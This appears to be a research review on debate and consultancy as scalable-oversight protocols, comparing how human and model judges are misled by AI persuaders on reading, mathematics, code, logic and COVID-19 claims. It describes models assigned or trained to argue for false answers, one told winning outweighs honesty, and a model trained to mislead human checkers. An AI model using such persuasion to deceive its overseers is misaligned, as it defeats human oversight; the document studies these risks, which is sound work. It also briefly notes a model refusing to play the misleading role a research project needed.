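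The judges disagreed about which debaters were best. GPT-4-Turbo ranked the best-of-16 version of Claude 2.1 fourth out of 20, while Claude 2.1 ranked it seventh and GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked it eighth. Both also ranked the GPT-4-Turbo debaters that had used critiques higher. Some of the skill that best-of-N adds is apparently just a good fit with the scoring model's preferences. One judge's rating is therefore only a rough guide to how persuasive another will find the debater, and the difference may be larger when the other judge is a person.

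### How much of this is true of human judges?

Only AI models judged the tournament and the full range of consultants. The evidence that the gap between true-side and false-side ratings widens, and that accuracy falls steadily as consultants improve, therefore comes only from model judges.

The closest equivalent for human judges is a test that Khan and colleagues ran in January 2024 with two weaker persuaders, covering 32 questions and 519 judgements. The persuaders were a best-of-4 version of Claude 2.1 and a best-of-16 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo. Model judges had rated them 79 and −60, compared with 141 for the GPT-4-Turbo persuader in the main experiment.

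When either of the weaker persuaders debated, people judged less accurately than in any earlier experiment with GPT-4 models. This supports the broad claim that both human and AI judges reach more accurate verdicts in debates between strong persuaders than in debates between much weaker ones.

But people's accuracy did not closely follow the persuaders' ratings. People were about equally accurate with the two weaker persuaders, whose ratings were 139 points apart. Their accuracy dropped with GPT-4-Turbo, which was rated only 62 points above Claude 2.1. Khan and colleagues conclude that different things persuade people and models.

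It is also possible that people judged mainly by the quality of the quotes. GPT-4-Turbo was much more reliable at quoting the story than the other two models, and most human judges said they relied mainly on quotes. In that case, people's accuracy would depend on whether a debater could find the right passage, and differences in style that influenced a model judge would matter less.

The test can't settle this, because it had only three levels of persuader, each based on a different model. The weaker persuaders also argued about different questions from those in the main experiment. The new questions may have been harder, although differences in accuracy between earlier batches had been fairly small. People were right 86% to 92% of the time in all the earlier batches with static debates.

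The persuaders in those earlier batches ranged from a plain version of GPT-4 to GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, yet people's accuracy stayed within those 6 points. The researchers also changed the prompts, word limits and questions between batches, which could hide a modest effect. Still, the human results show a benefit from using a better model but no clear benefit from optimising a given model to be more persuasive, whereas Khan and colleagues found both benefits for model judges.

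In consultancy, the two weaker models persuaded people much less often than GPT-4-Turbo did. That alone doesn't show whether people were more accurate with the weaker models, because they may have rejected more wrong answers, more right answers, or both.

Michael and colleagues provide a second comparison, because their human persuaders were more skilful than GPT-4. Judges were 6 points more accurate in debates and 6 points less accurate in consultancies with the human persuaders than with GPT-4. This is the same pattern as with model judges, but neither difference was statistically significant. Human and AI persuaders also differ in ways other than skill, so skill may not explain the differences in accuracy.

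More recent evidence gives some reason to doubt that people will continue to find true claims more convincing than false ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared human and AI persuaders who argued for true or false claims. In one of its experiments, human persuaders were significantly more convincing when they defended the truth, but AI persuaders were not. The AI persuaders were also more convincing overall, so one explanation is that a claim's truth has less effect on how convincing it is as persuaders become more skilful.

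The other explanation is that people find it hard to lie, which would make human persuaders unusually weak when they defend a falsehood. If greater skill is what reduces the truth's advantage, better persuaders will mislead people more often. But if the difference arises because people find lying hard, we can infer little from it about what will happen as AI persuaders improve.

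## Does the result depend on the task and on how strong the judge is?

In the reading experiments, debaters could help a judge just by quoting a story that the judge couldn't see. In mathematics and programming, the judge can see the whole problem, so a debater has to point out something the judge has missed or failed to work out. Experiments with model judges suggest that this helps some of them a lot and others not at all, but there is very little evidence about human judges.

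### Early tests without a hidden text

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested model judges on nine sets of questions. Three sets came with an article that only the persuaders could read. Five had no hidden text and covered school mathematics, formal logic, graduate-level science, general academic subjects and common misconceptions. The ninth set combined text with images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants. The judges were another copy of Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

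On the questions with a hidden article, the results resembled those of Khan and colleagues. Every judge except the weakest was more accurate after debate than unaided, and all of them did best when they simply read the article. On the five sets with no hidden text, judges still did better with debate than with consultancy, but only one of the four did better than with no arguments at all:

| Judge | Accuracy after debate, compared with no arguments |
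|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (as strong as the debaters) | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to benefit much from a debate, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had little to gain because the debaters were copies of itself. The two judges of intermediate strength are closest to the intended use of debate, and they gained little or nothing from it.

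The researchers also read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical mistake of its own, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. The other 12 were about common misconceptions. Half of those questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited its answer.

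Telling judges to reason step by step before deciding made no difference or made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weaker judges then relied on their own reasoning and ignored better reasoning from the debaters. They also point out that developers mostly train models to answer questions directly, so a judge with some training on debates might do better.

In a comparison of five debaters, those rated more persuasive led to somewhat more accurate verdicts on questions with a hidden article, but brought no clear benefit on questions without a hidden text. On the latter, the debaters' ratings were closer together and the judge's accuracy varied less, perhaps because a judge who can see the whole problem depends less on what the debaters tell it. Five debaters with similar ratings are a weak test of any trend, and they had no chance to refute each other because each gave only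 an opening argument.

A small replication used 100 school mathematics problems, four judge models and seven debaters. Judges were only slightly more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and they did not consistently beat their unaided accuracy. More persuasive debaters did not lead to more accurate verdicts.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, got a better result for debate on problems of the same kind. They measured how much a persuader gains by defending the truth:

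agent score difference = log(*p* when the persuader defends the true answer) − log(*p* when it defends the false one)

Here *p* is the probability that the judge gives to the persuader's answer. If the judge gives 0.8 to true answers and 0.6 to false ones, the difference in ln *p* is about 0.29. Debate produced the largest difference in favour of true answers of any protocol tested, and more persuasive debaters widened it. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer without help. It also did worse than showing the judge one argument with no chance to ask questions, so questioning the consultant may have made the judge easier to mislead.

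Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used only 100 problems and one judge, GPT-4o-mini. Their result casts doubt on the earlier finding that persuasiveness makes no difference in mathematics, but the study is too small to establish that it does make a difference.

### A proposer and a critic

The most detailed evidence comes from Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested newer models on 976 programming-contest problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. In June 2026 they added competition mathematics in a follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*

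In their version of debate, one model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads it and decides whether to agree or disagree, so neither is assigned an answer. The two then exchange arguments, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the matching form of consultancy, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic.

This makes consultancy a fairer baseline, because nobody has to defend an answer they think is wrong. Kenton and colleagues had already tested consultants who choose their own answers. On questions with no hidden text, the consultants chose correctly 84% of the time, but judges believed them about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. When the consultant faced an opponent, judges caught many more of the wrong answers, but they also rejected some right ones.

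The drawback is that neither model is trying to mislead the judge, so the experiment tests whether criticism helps a judge catch honest mistakes and is less informative about deliberate deception. One commenter on the follow-up post said the protocol was closer to "a scaffolded grader" (a grader with some extra help) than to adversarial debate.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculated:

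F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect ones. Each F1 score combines precision, the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right, with recall, the share of solutions of that kind that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 penalises judges who accept every solution. If a proposer is right 60.8% of the time, such a judge is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 37.8 out of 100.

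### How much did judges gain?

The table gives macro-F1 out of 100. The numbers in the Qwen and gpt-oss names are sizes in billions of parameters.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
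| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

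Judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy in five of the eight pairings: both on logic, one of three on code and two of three on mathematics. In plain accuracy, the gains were about 11 percentage points on logic, 7.6 on code, and 2.5 and 5.0 on mathematics.

The same commenter worried that macro-F1 might favour debate, because it gives higher scores to judges who give the two verdicts in more equal numbers. The choice of measure made a large difference in mathematics, where the larger Qwen judge gained 15.5 points of macro-F1 but only 2.5 points of accuracy. Elasky and colleagues checked their results with Youden's J, on which random guessing scores zero however often the judge says "correct". All five gains remained significant.

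The mathematics gains look even weaker when compared with the scores of judges that read only the solution. The gpt-oss judge scored 75.0 on solutions alone and 74.6 after debate, so debate beat consultancy only because consultancy lowered the judge's score. The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, did worse after a full debate than with the solution alone, and only the larger Qwen judge did better.

Gemini 3 Flash's errors on the logic puzzles show how a lone advocate can both help and mislead a judge. When it read only the solution, it rejected a right one on 10.8% of puzzles and accepted a wrong one on 13.3%. After the proposer defended the solution, the judge rejected a right one on only 0.8% of puzzles but accepted a wrong one on 18.3%. With a critic present, it rejected no right solutions and accepted a wrong one on 8.3% of puzzles. In training, accepting a wrong solution is usually the more harmful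 error, because it rewards the system for being wrong.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three code and logic pairings that gained, judges who also read the later exchanges reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. A second consultant, who wrote and defended a separate solution, did not produce a similar gain on code, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the critic's effect.

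Whether further rounds of debate help may depend on the task. Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) used a weak judge to select among a model's solutions. Letting the proposer answer its critic led to better selections on code and logic puzzles but worse ones on formal mathematical proofs. The main comparison covered only 28 questions.

### Why some judges gained nothing

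Debate showed no significant gain over consultancy in three pairings of judge and task: Qwen3-4B on code, Qwen3-4B on mathematics, and gpt-oss-20B on code. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a judge needs a certain level of capability to benefit from debate, and that this level depends on the task.

Elasky and colleagues propose that a judge benefits when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. The judge's ability to solve the problems doesn't alone determine whether it benefits. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles alone, yet it gained a lot, while the gpt-oss judge could solve 59% of the programming problems and gained nothing.

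Neither condition held in the two code pairings that failed. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at classifying solutions, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. To see whether judges had checked the criticism, the researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict. The larger Qwen judge did its own checking in 99% of these cases after consultancy and 98% after debate. For gpt-oss-20B the figure fell from 82% to 31%, and for Qwen3-4B from 67% to 53%. After debate, these two judges more often summarised what the two sides had said.

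In one debate, the gpt-oss proposer wrote a short program that printed 4 when the input was zero, but the correct output was 1. The critic pointed out that the program failed on zero, though it misstated what the program would print. The judge made a table of test cases and wrote that the program handled zero separately and printed 1. The program contained no such step, but the judge declared it correct with 99% confidence.

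The larger Qwen judge made better use of a similar objection. The task was to build a tree, a branching network of nodes, whose branch sizes added up to a given total. The program accepted some totals that were too small for any tree. When the judge had only the solution, it tried the examples from the problem statement and a trivial case, and accepted the program. After the critic explained what the smallest possible total was, the judge made up a test with three nodes and found the error.

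These examples fit the idea that judges have to check the criticism, but the evidence for that condition is weaker than for the first. No human confirmed Claude Opus's labels. The two conditions also failed together, so the experiment can't show whether both are necessary.

Even the successful judges seem to have mostly deferred to the critic. In all three code and logic pairings that gained, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's own, as would happen if the judge copied the critic's verdict. When the critic was wrong, the larger Qwen judge's recall on code fell from 0.875 to 0.466. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which probably explains part of the fall, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges mostly accept the critic's verdict without checking it.

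Deference could also explain the failures, because copying a critic who is no better than the judge doesn't help. If so, the gains depended on the critic being well informed and not trying to deceive the judge, and a persuasive, dishonest critic could badly mislead the judge.

### Stronger judges need less help

On the code task, Elasky and colleagues also replaced the larger Qwen judge with a model as strong as the debaters. The new judge scored 80.1 when it saw only the solutions, compared with 66.1 for the original judge, but after debate the two judges scored almost the same (83.7 and 83.3). The advantage of debate over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3.

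The judge's instructions also affected the result. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own test, which seems to have made the weaker judge reject too many correct programs in consultancy. With simpler instructions, debate's advantage was 7.3 points for the weaker judge and a statistically insignificant 1.9 points for the stronger one. The researchers consider 7.3 points the more reliable estimate for the original pairing.

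Weak judges, by contrast, can do worse with debate than with consultancy. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that this happened in 11 of the 16 conditions they tested with smaller models. In one coding condition, two proposers each defended their own program. When both programs were wrong, the judge was right 11% of the time after debate and 62% after consultancy. They suggest that the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and assumed that one of them must be right.

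Part of that result may come from bad test data. Elasky and colleagues later blamed ambiguous task descriptions and faulty tests for the judge's readiness to accept programs marked wrong. They found at least one such problem in 57% of the tasks in the original benchmark, so some of those programs may have been right.

Together, the experiments suggest that an argument helps when it contains information the judge lacks but can check. A verified quote from a story the judge can't see is ideal, because a program has already checked it. A failing test case for code is nearly as good if the judge can work through it. An argument helps little when the judge can already spot the error, and a judge who can't follow the objection has to decide whom to trust.

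The same reasoning should apply to people, but a person may be above the threshold on one task and below it on another. Most adults can tell whether a quote supports a claim about a story, while someone who can't program may be unable to check even a simple objection to a piece of code.

### What is known about people on these tasks

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which five people with no programming experience had to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. They were right in 8 of 10 debates in each pilot, and in 10 of 10 consultancies in the first pilot and 9 of 10 in the second.

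These numbers are too small to rank the protocols, and the persuaders argued poorly for wrong answers. In one example, a function counted the sentences that began with "I", and the input was "Hello world". The consultant defended the wrong answer, 1, by appealing to the "abstract" logic of the code, and the judge noticed that it couldn't give a concrete reason. The group's other model, Claude 3 Opus, often refused to mislead. The group dropped the project because it needed persuaders who could argue well for wrong answers. The group did not test model judges.

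Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, had people and small models check solutions to school maths problems, with no opponent to criticise the solutions. The researchers trained a larger model to write wrong solutions that the small models would accept. As training went on, people working under time pressure became worse at spotting the errors, while the small models became harder to fool. However, the researchers kept retraining the small models on solutions labelled right or wrong, so the comparison with people was not equal.

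*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides some evidence about people who can program. Ten students with Python experience checked programs, and 35 other people checked answers to reading questions. Both groups made more mistakes after the model was trained on human feedback. That experiment also showed people one answer at a time, without a debate.

Researchers have compared people and models as judges of AI debates only on factual claims and on questions about a text hidden from the judge. They have no matched human data for mathematics, code or logic, so the gains and the capability threshold have been shown only for model judges.

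| Task type | Evidence on AI persuaders | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | Both, on the same questions | Khan and colleagues | Khan and colleagues; Kenton and colleagues (2024) |
| Factual claims | Both | Rahman and colleagues; Carro and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Both, but only models have judged debates | Kirchner and colleagues (single solutions) | Kenton and colleagues (2024); Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues; Elasky and colleagues; Kenton and colleagues (2026) |
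| Code | Both, but with no matched comparison | *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* (five people); *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (single answers) | Elasky and colleagues; Elasky and Nakasako |
| Logic | Models only | None | Kenton and colleagues (2024); Elasky and colleagues; Elasky and Nakasako |

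## Who is harder to mislead on controversial claims, where judges hold strong beliefs?

People who judge a debate about an unfamiliar short story have no reason to prefer one answer, but many have firm opinions on a subject like COVID-19 before an AI system says anything. Those opinions could protect them from a false argument or make them more receptive to it. Rahman and colleagues tested people who held opposing views of the pandemic, then had language models assigned the same views judge the same kind of claim. A single adviser with the wrong answer persuaded half of the people who had started out right. Some of the models ended up more accurate than the people, but the experiment doesn't show that those models were harder to mislead.

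### Judges with opposing views of the pandemic

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 US residents through Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants, and selected 68 as judges. Half of the judges held mainstream scientific views. The other half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work.

The 121 claims came from a dataset whose creators had checked each one against scientific papers. One claim was that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps patients in hospital with COVID-19. Another was that men often have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure to the virus.

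OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for both the true and the false verdicts. The researchers gave it web sources to cite, including misinformation that supported the false side, and told it that winning mattered more than "absolute honesty". Judges saw the arguments and citations but not the sources themselves. They first called the claim true or false and rated their confidence. They then questioned the persuaders over three rounds and answered again. The study included 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions, each about 11 minutes long.

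The two groups were about equally accurate before the arguments. In the debate sessions, mainstream judges started at 64.2% and sceptics at 62.0%. A person's general view of the pandemic apparently does little to predict whether they know a specific fact, such as who produces more antibodies. All the judges had strong beliefs about the topic, but they may have had none about some of the claims.

### A wrong adviser changed half of the right answers

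Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. That small drop is the net result of large gains and losses. The table shows how often judges in the consultancy sessions ended up right, grouped by their first answer and the side the consultant took.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant's answer | Sessions | All judges | Mainstream | Sceptical |
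|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% | 91.2% | 88.1% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% | 39.5% | 60.9% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% | 77.5% | 72.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% | 9.3% | 27.7% |

Only 49.3% of judges who started with the right answer kept it when a consultant argued for the wrong one. The consultant did not cause every switch, since about 10% of judges gave up a right answer even when the consultant defended it.

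True answers were still easier to defend than false ones. Consultants with the right answer converted 75% of the judges who had been wrong, while consultants with the wrong answer converted 51% of those who had been right. Across all consultancies, people accepted 84% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones, a difference of 21 percentage points. In the reading experiment by Khan and colleagues, the difference was 56 points. Their judges had verified quotes, whereas the COVID-19 study had no check on whether sources were reliable or GPT-4o represented them fairly. The questions and judges also differed, so the missing check is only one possible reason for the smaller difference.

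Consultants arguing for the wrong answer changed the minds of 60.5% of the mainstream judges who had been right, but only 39.1% of the sceptics who had been right. Perhaps people who distrust official advice also distrust a confident AI system that cites sources, but Rahman and colleagues didn't test this explanation. In a statistical model that allowed for repeated judgements by the same person, mainstream judges had lower odds than sceptics of being right after consultancy (odds ratio 0.70), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 1.10, so the groups may not differ.

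### Debate halved harmful reversals

The counts below follow from the accuracy figures and the share of changed answers that Rahman and colleagues report. Each percentage is out of the judges who could have made that switch.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful reversals, all judges | 43 of 283 (15%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Harmful reversals, mainstream | 20 of 149 (13%) | 52 of 144 (36%) |
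| Harmful reversals, sceptical | 23 of 134 (17%) | 33 of 131 (25%) |
| Beneficial reversals, all judges | 74 of 165 (45%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |

Debate corrected wrong answers no more often than consultancy did. Its whole advantage came from the judges who were already right and stayed right.

The harmful reversal rates understate debate's advantage over consultancy because every judge in a debate heard someone argue for the false answer, but only about half of the judges in consultancies did. Among judges who started with the right answer and then heard a case for the false one, 15% switched in debates, where an opponent could respond, compared with 51% in consultancies.

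Confident judges were somewhat harder for a consultant to mislead. Judges who began with the right answer but low confidence (40% or less) switched to the wrong one in 40.7% of consultancies, compared with 26.7% for those who began at 70% or more. In debates the rates were similar, at 11.8% for the less confident judges and 13.1% for the more confident ones.

Debate may be worse than consultancy at correcting judges who are confident but wrong. It corrected 33.3% of them, compared with 41.9% for consultancy. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29), but a plausible reason for it is that a debate always includes someone who defends the judge's mistake, while a consultant with the right answer argues against it unopposed.

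Consultancy also made people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Some judges reported less than 50% confidence in their own answer to a true-or-false question, so they can't all have treated the scale as a probability. This affects the absolute scores more than the comparison between debate and consultancy.

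### How solid is the human result?

All 68 judges did consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more careful and had already practised on an average of six or seven claims. Their accuracy before the arguments was only about 2 points higher than in the consultancies, so they didn't know much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. This selection and practice could explain some of debate's 10-point lead in final accuracy. Randomly assigning people to the two protocols would have avoided the problem.

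Repeated sessions by the same person aren't independent. Someone who trusts every citation will repeat the same kind of mistake, so 448 sessions provide less information than one session from each of 448 people would. Rahman and colleagues allowed for this when they compared mainstream and sceptical judges, but their test of harmful reversals treated every session as independent.

The correction probably wouldn't overturn the main result. If results from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the standard errors would grow by roughly 30%. Debate's lead in final accuracy would then be about 2.5 standard errors instead of 3.2, which is still unlikely to be chance. The evidence that debate helps mainstream judges more than sceptics is much weaker. Debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and by 4.7 among sceptics, but the difference between those two effects was not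 significant in the model that allowed for repeated judgements (p = 0.13).

### Models with a person's opinions

For the second study, Rahman and colleagues created a persona for each human judge, a written description that a model is told to adopt. It included the person's age, gender, education, politics and religion, and their yes-or-no answers to 13 questions about COVID-19. GPT-4o then judged claims as that person. In one version, the persuaders also received the description, with instructions to use it to their advantage. The researchers also tested GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, without personas.

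| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona the debaters didn't know | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona the debaters knew | 78.5% |

Letting the debaters tailor their arguments did no visible harm, perhaps because both sides could do it.

Every kind of judge was less accurate after consultancy than after debate. Qwen2.5-7B had the largest difference, 19 points, and scored about 52% after consultancy, close to guessing. The other models had smaller differences, so GPT-4o must have scored above 50% without a persona and above 58% with one. People scored 60.0%.

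A lone consultant could mislead the models too. In a further test without personas, consultants arguing for the wrong answer sharply lowered the accuracy of both GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, while those arguing for the right answer raised it. GPT-4o was more accurate with a strong consultant than with a weak one, but both swayed Qwen2.5-7B equally. Debate gave steadier results, although GPT-4o's accuracy depended partly on whether the honest debater spoke first.

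The same pattern appeared when the two models judged 184 claims about climate change. But about 80% of those claims were true, so a judge who called every claim true would have scored about 80% without reading the arguments. In the final version of the paper, Rahman and colleagues extend the human study to climate claims and put debate's advantage over consultancy at 4% to 10% across the two topics. The advantage on COVID-19 claims was 10 points, so it was presumably about 4 on climate claims.

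### Are the persona judges more reliable?

Rahman and colleagues conclude that persona-based models oversee AI systems more reliably than the corresponding people, because the models were about 8 points more accurate after debate. Part of that lead may have existed before the debate began. Unlike the people, the model judges were asked for a verdict only at the end, so nobody can calculate the personas' gain from debate or their harmful reversals. Carro and colleagues did record a model's answers before the debate.

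The further test of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B without personas did include a no-argument baseline. Rahman and colleagues write that Qwen2.5-7B "sometimes even improves" on this baseline after debate, which implies that it often didn't. A model's accuracy after debate may therefore depend more on what it already knew than on the arguments.

GPT-4o may well have learned the answers in training, since it came out in 2024, after the claims and the scientific papers behind them were public. But without a persona it was no more accurate than the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B, which would be surprising if it had simply memorized the right answers. It may have learned many of them but been persuaded by the debaters to answer some wrongly. Measuring each persona's unaided accuracy would help to separate these possibilities.

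Climate claims raise the same difficulty. In *Automated Fact-Checking of Climate Change Claims with Large Language Models* (2024), a system of debating models reliably reached the scientific consensus even when one of them argued for climate denial. But the system drew on authoritative sources such as Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model would resist false arguments on a question where it had neither the reports nor the relevant training.

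The persona judges also received different instructions. They were told to count evidence as verified only if it came with a source link, to challenge claims without proper citations and, in debates, to watch for repeated evidence. GPT-4o without a persona received more general advice about weighing sources. Such changes can matter a great deal, as Khan and colleagues found when they relabelled quotes. The extra rules could account for some or all of the 8 or 9 points that personas seemed to add. Giving GPT-4o the same rules without a persona would be a simple test of this.

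A weakness of these rules is that a link shows only that a source exists, not that it is reliable or that the debater has described it correctly. The false side had links to misinformation. A persuader trained to exploit a judge that follows these rules could learn to attach a link to every claim.

### One model in many roles

Besides arguing and judging, GPT-4o screened the claims, matched them to participants and expanded short search results into the source texts that the persuaders cited. It screened for claims whose true and false versions would both seem believable to non-experts. If GPT-4o removed claims that seemed obvious to it, the remaining ones may have been unusually hard for it, which would understate its accuracy relative to people. But it may also have kept claims whose wording or subject suited it. The researchers reviewed the selection by hand, which reduces the problem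 but doesn't remove it.

Using GPT-4o as both debater and judge probably favoured the truth. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold. If GPT-4o held the correct view on most claims, the debater arguing for the truth had an advantage, which helped both human and AI judges. An adviser that believed the falsehood, or that developers had trained to defend it well, might mislead either kind of judge more often. The GPT-4o judge also faced no capability gap, because the debaters were the same model and differed only in having the sources.

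### Does a persona act like a belief?

In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), models debated 131 moral dilemmas about relationships, and their personas affected both their initial positions and the outcomes. Political ideology and personality had the largest effects. But a model can adopt a political outlook on a moral dilemma without contradicting its factual knowledge. GPT-4o with a sceptical COVID-19 persona is told both to judge as someone who thinks vaccines are unsafe and to determine the truth. It may have followed the second instruction and largely ignored the first.

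A comparison of individual verdicts supports this suspicion. The persona made GPT-4o more accurate, but it didn't make the model agree more often with the judge it was supposed to imitate. After debate, GPT-4o agreed with the human judge on 67.9% of verdicts without a persona and 66.1% with that judge's persona.

Rahman and colleagues tested these agreement rates against 50%, but that baseline is too low, because two accurate judges will often agree just by both being right. If the personas are right 78% of the time, people are right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on about 61% of claims (0.78 × 0.70 + 0.22 × 0.30). The personas' actual agreement with people was only 5 points higher. On the same assumption, GPT-4o without a persona, at 70% accuracy, would agree with people on 58% of claims, and its actual agreement was 10 points higher.

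The result for sceptics fits least well with the idea that personas reproduce beliefs. After debate, GPT-4o agreed with sceptics on 70.4% of verdicts without a persona and on 64.8% when imitating them. The gap could be chance, but a persona that reproduced their beliefs should have raised agreement.

Personas imitated people better in consultancy, where they raised the model's agreement with people from 52.2% to 64.7%. But the model differed from the person it was imitating on more than a third of verdicts, so a developer who wants to know whether sceptical people would believe a false argument still has to ask them.

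## Do people gain from AI debate where models do not?

Carro and colleagues asked people and models for an answer before and after the arguments, so their results show how much each kind of judge gained. Their paper's title says that people correct their judgments through debate while weaker AI models do not. People did improve, while most of the models didn't. But people started with far more wrong answers, and three of the five commercial models corrected a larger share of their mistakes than people did. All five were also far more accurate than people after the arguments.

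### A hundred pairs of statements

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion, exoplanets and lab-grown embryo models. For each topic they wrote a true and a false general belief, then ten pairs of more specific statements that follow from those beliefs. One of the pairs about supersonic aircraft looks like this, in paraphrase:

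| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| General belief | People have built aircraft that fly faster than sound | Nobody has managed to build an aircraft that does so reliably |
| Specific statement | A US ban on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s held back a market that already existed | The US funded early research on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, then gave up because it wasn't viable |

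Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the specific statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The debates had no hidden text and no program to verify quotes, so a debater could make things up. Each debater had to stay consistent with the matching general belief. In the supersonic debate, one debater described Concorde's passenger service, while the other insisted that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". A judge who had heard of Concorde could reject that argument immediately.

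The human judges were 507 people recruited through Prolific. Each was placed in one of five conditions: consultancy, two versions of debate, and two kinds of group discussion. Each person judged only one session, so they had no chance to learn how the persuaders behaved. Participants first said which general belief they held. Where necessary, the researchers dropped some at random so that about half of each group held the false belief. Participants then chose between the two specific statements, read the arguments and chose again. The model judges gave more than 75,000 verdicts.

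### Debate helped people, but consultancy didn't

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Right before the arguments | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.25%) |
| Right after the arguments | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.75%) |
| Harmful reversals | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Beneficial reversals | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = .028), even after correcting for the paper's many tests. As in the COVID-19 study, far fewer people gave up right answers after debate than after consultancy, but debate did not correct more wrong ones.

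Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while their accuracy fell slightly. After debate, their confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, and their accuracy improved.

In the other version of debate, 89 people read a debate about one pair of statements and then answered a question about a different pair on the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the one after it. Carro and colleagues take this to suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions. The evidence is weak, because the 95% confidence interval for the final score runs from 49% to 67%, which includes chance accuracy.

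### Did people improve only because they started so low?

Flipping a coin would get 50% of these questions right on average. People in the main debate group started at 41.3%, and their final score isn't clearly better than guessing. If 92 people flipped coins, there would be about a 9% chance that at least 53 were right. This group's results alone show that people became more accurate, but not that they could tell true statements from false ones after a debate.

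A starting score below 50% can exaggerate a gain. People who don't know the answer may guess again when asked a second time, which pulls a low score up towards 50% even if the arguments had no effect.

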